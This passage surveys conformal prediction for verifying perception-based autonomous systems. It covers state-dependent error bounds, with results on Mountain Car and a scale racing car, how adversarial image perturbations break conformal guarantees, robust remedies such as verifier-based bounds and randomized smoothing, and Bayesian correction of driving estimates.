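The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) points out that the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. A poor network gets a large bound. The 5% is an average over all images, so the network's error might exceed the bound on 1% of bright images and 30% of dark ones, as long as dark images are rare enough.

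A guarantee for one image is weak for a moving car, which takes many images a second. To cover a whole run, one can record N complete runs, take the largest error in each and apply the formula to those N numbers. The result holds for new runs with the same length, controller and distribution of starting states.

Conformal shielding uses statistical error bounds at run time. The perception system outputs a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set.

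### Bounds that vary with the state

A single error bound has to allow for the states in which the network performs worst. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the states into M regions. For each region, it records each run's largest error there and computes a conformal bound with a failure probability of α/M. The chance that a run exceeds any of the M bounds is then at most α. The reachability tool Verisig computes the reachable sets for errors within these bounds, and the real run stays inside these sets with probability at least 1 − α.

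The test system was Mountain Car, a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first gain momentum on the opposite slope. A network estimated the car's position from an image, while the controller received the exact velocity. Waite and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs, half of them for calibration, and aimed for 95% confidence over 90 steps.

| Error bound | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
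|---|---|---|
| One uniform bound | 0.939 | 1,066 seconds |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 seconds |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 seconds |
| Bound that varies with time | 0.225 | 1,044 seconds |

The optimised regions reduced the largest reachable set to about an eighth of its size under the uniform bound. The search algorithm that chose them gave extra weight to states that the car visits often or early in a run, since early errors have the most time to grow. Adding regions doesn't always shrink the largest set, which measured 0.230 with four equal regions but 0.520 with five. More regions also require more computation, because a reachable set that overlaps several regions splits into branches that the tool must follow separately.

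The network had been trained on sharp images with varying contrast, but these images were blurred. The bounds were still valid because the calibration runs had the same blur. If the blur had appeared only after calibration, the guarantee would not have applied.

A longer study, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, allows the failure probability to differ between regions and merges similar branches. It adds a model of a 1/10-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar, verified with 95% confidence over 50 steps. The baseline for the car is time-varying bounds rather than a uniform bound, and the gain is small. The reachable sets had a total area of 2.456 square metres, against 2.469 for the best time-varying bound. The tool proved that the car stays 20.95 cm from the walls, against at most 19.99 cm with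 time-varying bounds. The computation took 212.5 hours. Merging more branches cut this to 49.3 hours but reduced the proven distance to 8.99 cm.

### Why an attack invalidates the bound

Suppose the 99 calibration errors come from unaltered images and give a bound of 0.5 metres. An attacker then makes the network overestimate every distance by at least 1 metre. Every new error exceeds the bound, although under the guarantee at most 5% should. The guarantee fails because a new error no longer comes from the same process as the calibration errors, so its rank among them is not random. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* reports that perturbations too small to see can drastically reduce how often a conformal set contains the correct answer.

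*Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) offers one remedy, which covers perturbations that follow a particular distribution. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) contrasts this with protection against every perturbation up to a given size, which is needed when an adversary can choose any perturbation within that limit.

### Restoring the guarantee, and what it costs

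*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini et al., 2024) provides that protection by reintroducing the network verifier, either before deployment or at run time.

Before deployment, the verifier bounds the worst error that any permitted perturbation could cause on each calibration image. For image yᵢ with true distance dᵢ, this means a number

sᵢ ≥ |κ(y′) − dᵢ| for every y′ within ε of yᵢ.

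The new bound is the 95th smallest of the 99 worst-case errors, say 1.6 metres instead of 0.5. When an attacker alters a new image, the error cannot exceed the worst-case error for that image. That worst-case error is exchangeable with the other 99, so it is at most 1.6 metres with probability at least 95%. The car doesn't need to run a verifier while driving.

At run time, the verifier instead bounds the estimate around the received image, as in GUARDIAN, the safety filter for the taxiing aircraft. If κ_min and κ_max are these bounds, the true distance lies in

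[κ_min − q, κ_max + q]

with a probability of at least 1 − α, where q is the ordinary conformal bound. GUARDIAN has to assume its clean error, while q comes from data and has a stated confidence.

The verifier must include the unaltered image among those it considers, and *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* warns that this doesn't happen automatically for every type of attack. If an attacker can only add light, for example, the original pixel values are lower than the received ones, so the verifier has to check lower values.

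Both versions avoid a global bound over all pairs of images and replace the unproved limit on the clean error with a statistical one. However, they require analysing the network, and if the verifier's bounds are loose, the interval is wide. In a test on small photographs with ε = 0.02 and 90% confidence, Jeary and colleagues found that the sets of possible labels were similar in size to ordinary conformal sets, which lose their guarantee under attack.

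Randomized smoothing can replace the verifier. Gendler and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021. It raises the conformal threshold by ε/σ, where σ is the noise level. According to Jeary and colleagues, later work found the guarantee invalid because the method estimates its smoothed scores from a finite number of samples. The corrected version, RSCP+, accounts for the sampling error, but it often returns a set of every possible label, which is of no use to a controller.

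Other methods reduce these drawbacks. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) bounds the effect of an attack on each score separately instead of raising the threshold by the same amount for all. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input, so a bound follows from the network's design. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a recent method that needs only one randomly altered copy of each input.

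All these guarantees also assume that the next image, before any alteration, is exchangeable with the calibration images. In a closed loop, an attacker can break this assumption without exceeding ε, because altering one image can steer the car to a place it would seldom reach in ordinary driving, where the error on clean images may be larger.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) deals with a similar shift. A new controller also takes a system to different states, so the method adds to the conformal threshold a bound on how much the change of controller can raise the error score. A bound for attacks would have to cover how much the clean error can grow wherever an attacker might steer the car. State-dependent bounds could help to calculate this bound, but only for regions with enough calibration data.

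### Correcting the estimates

A system can also use data on past errors to correct an estimate before the controller acts on it. Miao and colleagues, whose cruise control acts on the riskiest state compatible with the network's output, correct three estimates this way: the car's heading relative to the lane, its distance from the lane centre and its distance to the car ahead. The estimates come from two existing networks, the object detector YOLO and the lane finder LaneNet.

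The correction uses 5,000 pairs of true states and network estimates from three hours of simulated driving, in 20 weather settings and on three lane shapes. Miao and colleagues used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, whose random weights mean that its output can vary between runs. Running it repeatedly on one estimate produces a set of possible true states. A state's risk score rises as the car gets closer to a collision or to the edge of its lane.

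The theorem guarantees that the car stays safe under two main conditions. The set must always contain the true state, and any action that is safe in one state must also be safe in every less risky state. The set contained the true state for only 91.2% of the test data. In all 12 scenarios that the correction failed to rescue, the set had missed the true state at some point.

The condition on risk is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead, since braking hard enough for a gap of 20 metres is also enough for one of 25 metres at the same speeds. It can fail for lane position. Suppose the set contains one state 1.5 metres left of the centre and another 1.4 metres right. The state on the left is riskier, so the controller steers right, which could take the car out of its lane if the car is actually on the right.

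A conformal margin around the set could replace the measured 91.2% with a chosen probability, but only for weather and roads like those in the calibration data.
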